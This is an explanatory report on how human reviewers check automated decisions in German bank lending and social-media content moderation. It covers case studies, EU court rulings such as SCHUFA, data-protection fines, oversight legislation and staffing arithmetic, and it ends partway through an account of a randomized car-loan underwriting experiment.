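# Human review of automated decisions in lending and content moderation: what the case studies show about oversight failures

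## How loans and posts are decided, and where people take part

Banks and social-media platforms make large numbers of decisions about individuals, and both have handed much of that work to software. Banks use it to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay, and platforms use it to estimate whether a post breaks their rules. People still take part, usually to check what the software proposes or to decide the cases it cannot settle. Engineers and lawyers often call such a person a "human in the loop". Here, a reviewer is anyone who checks or makes a decision after seeing a system's output, such as a loan officer, a risk analyst or a content moderator. The output is called the recommendation, and it may be a proposed outcome (approve, reject, keep, remove) or a score that implies one.

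Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that software makes alone, which gives companies a reason to employ reviewers. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) note in *Crediting Humans* that some organisations have responded by adding a person as a formality. Whether a reviewer makes any difference depends on at what stage they take part and what they are allowed to do there.

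### A loan application

Züger and her co-authors, who work mainly at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, reconstructed how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. Banks commonly involve more people in decisions on loans above that amount. The researchers searched the literature, held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, and then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers, and representatives of the financial supervisor BaFin and of Schufa, the credit bureau that German banks usually consult. The researchers used the transcripts to build a model of who passes what to whom and to list the factors that influence the people involved.

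Suppose a woman applies for 20,000 euros to buy a car, either online or with a front-desk adviser at a branch. The bank rates her using its own records of her income, spending and account history. A credit bureau, a company that collects payment data on individuals from many firms, supplies a score based on such things as missed payments and the number of loans and credit cards she already has. The bank's system combines the rating and the score and shows the adviser a traffic light. Green means the bank should approve the loan, red means it should refuse, and yellow means the system has reached no clear result, in which case the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst for review. The rules that determine which cases the software decides and which go to a reviewer are called routing, and here they depend mostly on the colour of the light. The bureau's score can weigh heavily in the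 result, and the EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment that a decision which "draws strongly" on such a score can count as automated even with a person involved.

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write in *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, a longer German report on the same research, that front-desk advisers have in effect no discretion over a clear case, whether green or red. Advisers can look up the score and the data behind it, but the screen does not show them by default, and the experts described looking them up as unusual. A red case gets a second examination at a higher level only if the adviser notices something exceptional or the customer expressly asks for one. In a yellow case, the adviser may add an opinion, but it does not bind the analyst.

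According to the experts, an analyst decides one or two cases a day, has access to everything the bank knows about the applicant, and is largely free to set the rating aside. One credit-risk expert explained that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. Either would be an override, a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation. A yellow light doesn't recommend an outcome, but the rating behind it implies one. Another expert thought that regulators were coming to prefer automated processes to this kind of discretion.

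Some applications fit none of the three colours because the system never receives the fact that matters. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He had not expected the bank to lend to them, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process everything manually. In another case, a man close to retirement had accepted a severance payment that easily covered the ten months until his pension began, but the rating system recorded him as having no income. Facts about a borrower that the system's data fields don't capture are called soft information. A branch adviser can learn them in conversation, but an online form often has no free-text field for them. Züger and colleagues expect that with further automation, applicants will increasingly have to translate their circumstances into the fields provided, with nobody to help.

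Personal knowledge can also count against an applicant. The same adviser considered one business customer sound, but said colleagues in the credit department turned the customer down because the bank had once suffered a default in that industry. A financial researcher heard a bank's representative say at a conference that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee handling it had a bad feeling about it.

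The parental-leave, severance and industry examples may all come from one person. The conference paper presents them under two different anonymous job descriptions, but the German report attributes them all to one business-customer adviser at HypoVereinsbank, a large bank. According to Züger and colleagues, advisers in several interviews mentioned handling cases manually, so the practice is probably not confined to him, but how common it is remains unknown.

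According to the interviewees, the banks' systems applied if-then rules that managers had set and IT staff had programmed. They did not use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past cases. Managers explained this distinction, but employees who worked closely with the system called it AI, and the HypoVereinsbank adviser was unsure but thought it probably was AI. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an English summary of the research, warns that such gaps in knowledge may lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

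Researchers call these faults automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An analyst would show it if she had the severance agreement on her desk and still refused the loan because the system registered no income. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The refusal over an old default in the same industry might be an example, but only if the rating was more accurate, which nobody checked.

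Deference, unlike either of these, means adopting the recommendation without judging the case independently, as when an adviser approves a loan on a green light without opening the file. If the light is right, the applicant gets the correct decision and the bank saves time. But a reviewer who always defers will also let every mistake through.

Formal oversight is review that exists on paper but cannot or does not change outcomes because the reviewer lacks time, information, authority or incentive. The front-desk adviser who faces a red light comes close to this, since he lacks the authority to approve the loan and in practice rarely sees the score. But he can still pull an unusual case out of the automated process, which may decide the outcome for that applicant. Incentives can also constrain reviewers. Züger and colleagues point out that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong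 decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

The research is limited as evidence because it covers one country and relies on what people said about their own trade. The researchers had no lending records, so they could not count overrides or check whether loans that analysts approved despite a poor rating performed well. They leave a comparison between full automation and partial review to future work, and caution in the German report that practice at some banks may differ from their description. Their map of the process has stronger support, because they corrected it in several rounds against accounts from inside and outside the banks. Their conclusion that human knowledge is indispensable in lending has weaker support, because it reflects the beliefs of experienced people in and around the business, many of whom do the work in question.

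### A post

Platforms are the main source on how content moderation works. *How enforcement technology works* (2022), by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses three images as an example. The first contains a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third looks almost identical, but someone has changed two words, making the headline accurate. Suppose a user posts this corrected version.

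One automated check compares the upload with material that the platform has already judged to break its rules. Platforms keep digital fingerprints of such material, short codes that software computes from an image or video, in a matching bank. If a new upload matches a known item or comes very close to it, Meta's software acts on the upload automatically. This works well for memes and viral hoaxes, which people repost in enormous numbers. The difficulty lies in "very close". A loose setting catches the screenshot but also removes the corrected headline; a strict one spares the corrected headline and misses the screenshot. Meta concedes that people find the distinction fairly easy and that software finds it hard. (A wrong entry in the bank does more damage, since the software repeats it on every copy.)

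A classifier assesses material that is new to the platform. It is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a post belongs to a category such as hate speech or graphic violence. At Meta, a separate enforcement system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team. It might immediately delete a photograph that almost certainly shows graphic violence but send an ambiguous insult to a reviewer. Ambiguous posts correspond to the yellow-light cases at the bank.

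Users can also start the process by reporting a post, as when a student flags a classmate's comment as bullying. A person might not review the report, because if the software can analyse the reported post, it automatically takes action or takes none (Meta, 2024). Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and the company says too much of that time went on minor or plainly harmless posts.

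Posts that need human review wait in a queue, which Meta orders by severity, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. An apparent threat that thousands are sharing comes before a mild insult that ten people have seen. Yellow loan applications go to an analyst by procedure, but posts at the bottom of the queue are not guaranteed a review.

Each reviewer then works through an assigned queue, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024). A reviewer may need only a glance to judge an image of adult nudity that the software missed. Bullying is harder to judge because the same words can be cruel between strangers and harmless between friends, so the software sends uncertain cases to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. A racial slur can be an attack in one post and a word that members of the group have reclaimed in another. Meta sometimes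 gives reviewers background on such words. A reviewer who cannot settle a case may pass it to specialists, which is called escalation. The term also covers the earlier handover from software to person.

The platform may leave the post up, reduce its reach or remove it, and in serious cases it suspends the account. *Strengthening Trust* (Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues, 2025), a code of conduct for moderation from the same Berlin institute, calls the removal of legitimate content overblocking and the failure to recognise harmful content underblocking. The platform overblocks if it removes the corrected headline and underblocks if it leaves the screenshot of the false one online.

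The user who posted the corrected headline can appeal by asking the platform to review its decision. In the EU, she can also go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre is certified under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and hears disputes over removed posts and suspended accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It also hears complaints about posts that a platform has left up.

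Meta trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so the classifier can learn both their consistent mistakes and their good corrections. The German banks use if-then rules, so an analyst's override changes only one loan, and the rules stay the same until managers rewrite them.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which more advanced models take over wherever they have consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests. Meta reports that in early testing the new systems found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, but it does not give sample sizes or define a mistake. Meta says people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against the disabling of an account. It makes no equivalent promise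 for appeals over single posts.

### What reviewers are there to do

The adviser, the analyst and the moderator do different jobs, and correcting the software is only one of them. In a 2023 law-review article, the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguished nine roles for people in automated processes, and Züger and colleagues built their own analysis on that work. One person can have several roles at once. A reviewer in a corrective role fixes an error, adjusts the output to an unusual situation or counteracts a bias in the system. A moderator who restores the corrected headline is fixing an error. A person in a justificatory role supplies reasons, as an adviser does when she explains a refusal to the applicant. A person in an accountability role is there to bear responsibility, and possibly blame, for the result. Other roles include linking the system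 and the public, as a front-desk adviser does when he helps an applicant complete the form, and taking over when the system fails.

Züger and colleagues found that this scheme did not quite fit German lending. They proposed adding a role, special-case handling, for people with a mandate to recognise cases the system cannot process and deal with them another way. This role is modelled on the case of the parents on leave. They also widened the role of taking over after a failure to include yellow lights, where the system works as designed but hands the case to the analyst because its result is uncertain.

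These distinctions matter when judging whether a reviewer is doing the job, because an employee whose role is to take the blame can fulfil it without changing any outcome. According to Züger and colleagues' summary, Crootof and her co-authors criticise organisations that use people to absorb liability while giving them too little training or explanation of what they are meant to do.

Much of what happens to a loan applicant follows from rules that bank managers wrote long before she applied, and much of what happens to a post follows from policies and training data that other teams at the platform prepared. Describing oversight as one person watching one machine leaves out this earlier work. *Better Together* (Stenzel and Kettemann, 2026) criticises narrow "human-in-the-loop" thinking in moderation on similar grounds, and treats the outcome as the joint product of people and machines. A diligent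 reviewer can still have little effect if the important decisions were made earlier.

### Volume and feedback

Lending and moderation differ most obviously in scale. A lending analyst who decides one or two cases a day handles a few hundred a year. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or nearly two million a day, according to company figures reported by the trade publication TechArena (2026). The removals amounted to about 0.5 per cent of uploads. Automated systems detected and took down 152.6 million of the removed videos, or 87 per cent, and TikTok reinstated 8.4 million after further review.

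Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, another secondary account, reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, including comments and advertisements as well as videos. Automated systems handled 93.8 per cent of the violating content without prior human review. That leaves roughly seven million removals that involved a person beforehand, a figure that excludes posts a reviewer examined and decided to keep. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) reports that the number of moderators for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026.

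At such volumes, even a modest error rate affects many people. Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of them, and by its own measure more than 90 per cent of the removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent of those on Instagram were correct. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta puts these mistakes at less than 0.1 per cent of all content, but even a tenth of that rate would mean tens of millions of wrongful removals in three months. No platform could spend half a day on each of them, as a risk analyst can on a loan.

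The other difference is in what the organisation learns afterwards. A bank can see within months whether a borrower has started to miss payments, and by the end of the term it knows whether she repaid. This information has a large gap because, as Züger and colleagues observe, only loans that a bank has granted can be checked for default. If a rule refuses every applicant in some group as too risky, there will be no repayment records to show whether the rule was wrong. Still, for the loans it grants, the bank has a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

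Moderation seldom has anything comparable. Anyone can check whether the corrected headline is accurate, but no later event settles whether a joke was hateful. Mobile Marketing Reads reports that 97.6 per cent of TikTok's automated decisions in the EU were later confirmed as accurate. The figure comes from TikTok's own report and measures how often the company later agreed with its own decisions. Kettemann and colleagues think automated systems cannot evaluate irony, regional idiom, religious and cultural symbols, topics that strongly affect marginalised groups, or posts about elections, protest or war. Careful people also disagree about many of these. Two moderators may receive the same background on a slur, read the same post and reach opposite conclusions, and the platform can only ask another person which of them was right.

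## Checking whether a person makes the decision

When a front-desk adviser signs a refusal that the bank's system proposed, the signature does not show who made the decision. A company whose decisions rest "solely" on automated processing, in the words of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), must give people more information and a way to contest the result. A bank could avoid these duties by having someone approve whatever the software proposes, unless courts check whether that person actually made the decision.

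### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit bureau Schufa sent it negative information about her. She asked Schufa what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. Schufa disclosed her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She took the case to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

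In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU derived three conditions from Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, including profiling (the use of personal data to evaluate someone), and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that Schufa's scoring was profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

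The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The bureau does know, but it could reply that it had made no decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the applicant invokes it. A bureau whose score amounts to a decision therefore needs one of three justifications: the decision is necessary for a contract between the applicant and the company making the decision, a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided such a justification.

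Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, pointed out that it was uncertain whether the score counted as a decision, and that the Court resolved this by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. The ruling therefore depends on that description being accurate. The judges examined no loan files, and a score that a bank only glances at is not a decision under this test.

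The test also cannot show whether reviewers examine the files. Analysts who study every file and analysts who sign without reading could both refuse applicants with low scores "in almost all cases." The Court did not have to distinguish between them, because it was asking whether the score determined what happened to OQ.

The judgment also creates a practical difficulty. vzbv (2026), the German federation of consumer organisations, says that when a score is decisive, applicants have the right to human review, to state their view and to contest the decision. But an applicant may need both a bureau employee, who can correct data and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, and a bank analyst, who can grant the loan but may not know how the bureau weighted the data.

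### What later cases added

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Information the agency later gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, states that the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. According to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell a customer how much different data would have changed the result, for example that her application would have succeeded if she had one fewer credit card. An agency that claims a trade secret must disclose the material to the authority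 or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA test to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, and the credit agency KSV1870. According to the trade publication PPC Land, an intermediary began submitting the customer's application at 13:25, the supplier's system sent a welcome message at 13:29, and at 13:30 it sent a rejection for insufficient creditworthiness. KSV1870 had estimated a 3.53 per cent probability of default within twelve months. After the customer complained, it recalculated the figure as 1.98 per cent, with no obvious change in the underlying data.

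KSV1870 argued that its scores were only recommendations. The authority disagreed because the supplier had relied on them exclusively, and it barred KSV1870 from calculating scores for automated decisions without explicit consent. It still let the supplier reject customers automatically, as long as the supplier explained the process and let them challenge the result. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month and had argued that checking each for half an hour would take about 18 full-time employees. That figure fits the lower volume; 10,000 applications would need roughly 31. The authority accepted that automation was necessary for the contracts. Whether a person reviews the decisions therefore does not by itself determine whether a process is lawful.

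Courts have since argued mainly about proof. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg took the view that the mere possibility that a score influenced a lender is not enough. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court likewise asks whether the score decisively guided the action of the company that received it (VwGH, 2026). This is hard for a rejected applicant to show, because she cannot see how the bank made its decision.

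Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026 in four cases brought by people who had asked Schufa in 2023 to explain their scores. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the judges set aside rulings in the claimants' favour because the Dresden court had not established that any of them had suffered a disadvantage. The judges also made disadvantage easier to prove. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains that a claimant need only show that Schufa sent a company her score and that the company turned her down at around the same time, and the court will then presume that the score was decisive.

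The lender holds most of the evidence that could rebut this kind of presumption. If a bank's analysts regularly approve people with poor scores and record why, Schufa can argue that the bank decided for itself. Without such records, the presumption will probably stand. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the rulings, welcomes the easier proof but objects that people gain a right to the deeper explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat.

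### Four questions about the reviewer

Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are closer to a checklist for reviewers than the SCHUFA judgment, which contains none. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Together, the guidelines and the judgment suggest four questions. Can the reviewer see the case? Do they have the authority to disagree with the recommendation? Do they ever disagree with it? Can they give their own reasons?

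The table applies them to the traffic-light process that Züger and colleagues describe.

| Question | Green or red light: front-desk adviser | Yellow light: risk analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Can he see the case? | He can look up the score and data, but seldom does | Yes, everything the bank knows |
| Has he the authority to differ? | No, though he can refer an unusual red case upwards | Yes |
| Does he ever differ? | Not on his own authority | Experts say he may; no counts exist |
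| Can he give reasons of his own? | Rarely, since he has not assessed the case | Yes, if he records them |

Going by these answers, software makes the decision in an ordinary green or red case, and the adviser communicates it. Applicants have little reason to contest a green light, although someone who receives a loan she cannot afford may come to regret it. In a red case, it is unclear whether the automated decision is Schufa's or the bank's, because both Schufa's score and the bank's own rating feed into the light. The adviser could not tell from the colour on his screen. Under the SCHUFA test, the decision is Schufa's if its score alone turns the light red in almost all cases. If the bank's data on income and spending usually determine the colour, the bank has made an automated decision of its own.

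When a caseworker examines a red case and has the power to approve it, as happened with the parents on leave, the bank can fairly call the result a human decision, even if the caseworker refuses the case.

The yellow case looks like a human decision, but the third answer is missing, and it is the only one based on what analysts do rather than on their job descriptions. An analyst who has never departed from a rating in 300 cases may have received accurate ratings or may have stopped checking them. Few overrides are therefore a reason to open some files, but they do not prove that the analyst defers to the ratings. The fourth question helps because an analyst who judged the case can usually point to something in it, such as a severance agreement or a second income that ends next year, while "the rating was poor" only repeats the recommendation.

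### The rules in late 2026

Article 22 sets the baseline in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would give a clear legal basis to arguments like the one about staffing costs that succeeded for Unsere Wasserkraft. The original wording applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt such a change.

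The new Consumer Credit Directive matters more for everyday loans. It applies from 20 November 2026 and covers credit of up to 100,000 euros, which includes the 20,000-euro car loan. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the applicant may demand human intervention. She can then get a comprehensible explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and have both the assessment and the decision reviewed. The lender has this duty only if she asks, but it cannot avoid the duty by adding a signature, because the right applies even when software did not decide alone.

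Germany is changing its scoring rules in the same legislation. Reuters reports that from 20 November Schufa must explain transparently how it calculates scores, whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage. This removes much of the dispute over proof for future requests. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised a draft for failing to create legal certainty and objected to its absolute ban on using address data.

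The EU's AI Act adds duties that concern the reviewer directly. Annex III classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to Annex III systems, including credit scoring.

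Even then, the Act may not apply to every lender. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the experts whom Züger and colleagues interviewed described the banks' systems that way. A bank could therefore give an adviser no discretion over a red light, and Article 14 would not require it to give him any. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, since it covers every kind of automated processing.

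Content moderation does not appear in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The nearest entry covers systems meant to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, and software that removes posts for breaking a platform's rules has a different purpose. A platform therefore has no human oversight duty under Article 14 of the Act for an ordinary moderation classifier. The Digital Services Act does require it to involve qualified staff when users complain, and Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to an automated suspension that seriously affects an account holder, such as a trader who sells through the account.

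The United Kingdom takes a different approach. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider the extent to which the decision was reached through profiling. The Act permits most such decisions, including significant ones, but sets tighter limits when a company uses sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender therefore has less need to present an automated refusal as an adviser's decision, although doing so would still let it avoid these safeguards if nobody checked whether the adviser had made the decision.

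### The Hamburg fine

Data protection authorities can impose fines when companies neglect these duties. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), describes a fine of 492,000 euros against an unnamed financial company. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit-card applications without human intervention, although the customers had good credit standing. When they asked for the reasons, the company did not adequately meet its legal duties to inform them.

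The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, fined the company over these inadequate answers. In his statement, he did not accuse it of lacking reviewers, and he noted that the GDPR allows automated decisions under narrow conditions. During the proceedings, the company cooperated extensively and worked hard to improve how it handled such requests, which substantially reduced the fine. The company accepted the fine, which made up nearly two thirds of the roughly 775,000 euros in fines that the authority had imposed that year by the end of September.

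Berlin's commissioner had earlier fined a bank 300,000 euros for a similar failure, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. The bank had automatically rejected a credit-card application without explaining why.

Both authorities penalised a failure to give customers a usable answer when they asked for reasons, which an outsider can observe. Neither case tested whether an employee had considered a file before signing it, which is much harder for an authority to establish. The fines give banks a reason to prepare better explanations, but they could also tempt a bank to add a signature and claim that its decisions are no longer automated. The four questions are therefore worth asking even where a bank employs reviewers.

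### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. The policies depend on reviewers to notice and correct errors, but the research suggests that reviewers cannot do this reliably. Green concludes that the rules give false reassurance. Because a person is nominally in charge, an agency can adopt a flawed system that it could not otherwise defend. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who followed it.

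As a remedy, Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both. He wrote about governments, and banks never put their scoring rules before the public in this way. Banks could more easily adopt the requirement for evidence, since they can test whether their analysts catch planted errors before citing analyst review as a safeguard.

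The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists twelve mistaken assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Two concern the technology. The first is that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers foresaw, and the second is that they will hand unusual cases to a person. The man with the severance payment shows how the second assumption fails in lending, because nothing in the system's data marked his case as unusual.

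Seven more assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't affect human judgement, that a decision supervised by a person is not automated, that reviewers have real authority, and that their tools let them use it. They also assume that a person and a machine together perform better than either alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The remaining three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to protect the people affected.

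In one of the paper's examples, from Poland, several of these assumptions failed together. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the classification, so an auditor who read only the procedure would have answered yes to the question about authority. But advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

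The Supervisor also gives a reason to be less confident in explanations than the CJEU is. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation. An explanation that helps an applicant contest a refusal may also make a reviewer more willing to accept the refusal.

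The paper explicitly offers no legal interpretation, and its evidence is uneven. Most of its examples come from medicine, transport, policing and welfare rather than lending, and its account of IBM's cancer software relies on a blog post. Its practical advice is still sound: where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply effective safeguards. The paper keeps human oversight as one safeguard among several, provided that reviewers can intervene, have the relevant information and the power to override, and have intentions that fit the role.

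Defenders of human review can reply that Green judges it mainly by whether it corrects errors, and that it has other purposes. The nine roles that Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors identify include accountability and protecting the dignity of the people affected. On this view, a woman who has lost a mortgage is owed a conversation with someone who will listen to her circumstances and answer for the result, even if the bank's error rate stays the same. Article 22 reflects this idea by giving people a right to express their point of view, separate from the right to contest the decision.

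This reply justifies less than current practice often assumes. It supports review when an applicant asks for it, but gives little support to routine sign-off by someone who never meets the applicant. It also depends on the reviewer having some power, since an applicant gains little from explaining herself to an adviser who can only repeat the colour of a light. Green's objection holds up better on accountability. The Supervisor uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as a car's front end absorbs a collision. An adviser without discretion over a red light is badly placed to answer for it, and the managers who set the threshold are not present.

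## Choosing which cases a person reviews

The managers who set a system's thresholds also determine how many cases reviewers see. Systems usually route cases by comparing a score, such as the estimated probability that a post breaks a rule, with two cut-offs. If a platform sets them at 0.20 and 0.95, its software leaves up every post that scores below 0.20, removes every post above 0.95 and sends the rest to a moderator. The German banks divide loan applications in the same way, using green, red and yellow lights.

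### Where the cut-offs come from

A platform could choose its cut-offs by comparing the expected loss from automated decisions with the loss from a review. Suppose that reviewers are always right and that each review counts as a loss of one unit. Removing a harmless post counts as a loss of 20 units to the platform and its users, and leaving a harmful one up counts as a loss of 5. At a score of 0.95, automatic removal is wrong one time in twenty, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 20, or one unit, the same as a review. Above that score, automatic removal has a lower expected loss than a review. At a score of 0.20, leaving the post up has an expected loss of 0.20 × 5, also one unit, so below that score it is better to leave the post up without a review. For material that endangers children, the loss from a missed post is far greater than 5 units, so the lower cut-off moves towards zero and many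 more posts go to reviewers.

The calculation depends on the scores being accurate. If a classifier gives a post containing a reclaimed slur a score of 0.97, the software deletes the post and no moderator sees it. As in the severance case at the bank, the mistake never reaches the middle band because the score indicates high confidence.

American car lenders use a version of this arrangement. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, explains that their software approves applicants with clean credit histories, rejects those with heavy debts or very low scores, and forwards others to a credit analyst. It also forwards applications with inconsistent data, such as a social security number that does not match the address. The analyst judges the application under the lender's guidelines, without seeing everything that went into the software's recommendation.

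In the loan records that Khoei studied, the chance that Nissan's finance company would decide a loan automatically jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 percentage points at a score of 660 and by 24 at 700. A single point on a credit score could therefore change whether a person or software made the decision. Capital One and Ford Credit automated almost all of their decisions, while Nissan's analysts decided more than half of its loans and Fifth Third Bank used only people. Each lender's share of automated decisions changed little between 2018 and 2022.

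### How staffing limits the middle band

A platform can send moderators only as many posts as they have time to read. Suppose that its users and software flag 1,000,000 posts a day and that it employs 1,000 moderators, each of whom reviews for six hours. At 60 seconds a post, each moderator reviews 360 posts a day and the team reviews 360,000. The other 640,000 get no review that day. If the platform let them wait, the backlog would grow to almost 4.5 million posts in a week.

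| Time per post | Reviews a day | Posts without a review | Moderators needed to review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 360,000 | 640,000 | 2,778 |
| 30 seconds | 720,000 | 280,000 | 1,389 |

Halving the time spent on each post doubles the number of reviews, and at 21.6 seconds a post the team could clear the whole queue. Whether this corrects more errors depends on how much rushing impairs the moderators' judgement. If they correct 80 per cent of the errors they see at 60 seconds a post but 40 per cent at 30, and errors are spread evenly through the queue, doubling the number of reviews will not correct any more errors.

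The platform can otherwise hire more people or narrow the middle band. In the earlier calculation, a shortage of moderators acts like a higher price for each review, because time spent on one post cannot go to another. If the price rises from one unit to two, the cut-offs move from 0.20 and 0.95 to 0.40 and 0.90. The software then removes posts at 0.92 and leaves up posts at 0.35, which a person would have reviewed before, although neither the posts nor the rules have changed. At four units, the band disappears and the software decides every case.

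Banks face the same limit at a much smaller scale. Ten risk analysts who each decide two cases a day can handle 20 applications, so a bank that receives 1,000 a day can refer only 2 per cent of them to an analyst. During the COVID-19 pandemic, car lenders that employed analysts had good reason to rely on them more, because the lenders' software had been trained on borrowers from calmer years. Khoei estimates that these lenders reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points. She attributes the small shift to analysts already being fully occupied and to the time it takes to hire and train new ones.

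### An experiment with car loans

Sending the software's hard cases to people makes sense only if people handle those cases better. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) could test this in *Rise of the Machines* because a large American car lender had assigned applications to software or employees at random. The lender specialised in subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records. It charged about 19 per cent interest on average, and nearly a quarter of its borrowers defaulted.

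A customer who wants to buy a car on credit applies through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders. Each decides whether to bid for the loan and at what interest rate, and the dealer picks a bid. Deciding whether to lend and on what terms is called underwriting. From 2013, the lender gave each application an equal chance of going to a human underwriter or to software that did the whole job alone. Neither dealers nor customers knew about the experiment. According to Jansen and colleagues, the lender assigned about 2 million applications in this way, and about 140,000 of them became loans. (Jansen and colleagues had earlier described the 140,000 as applications.)

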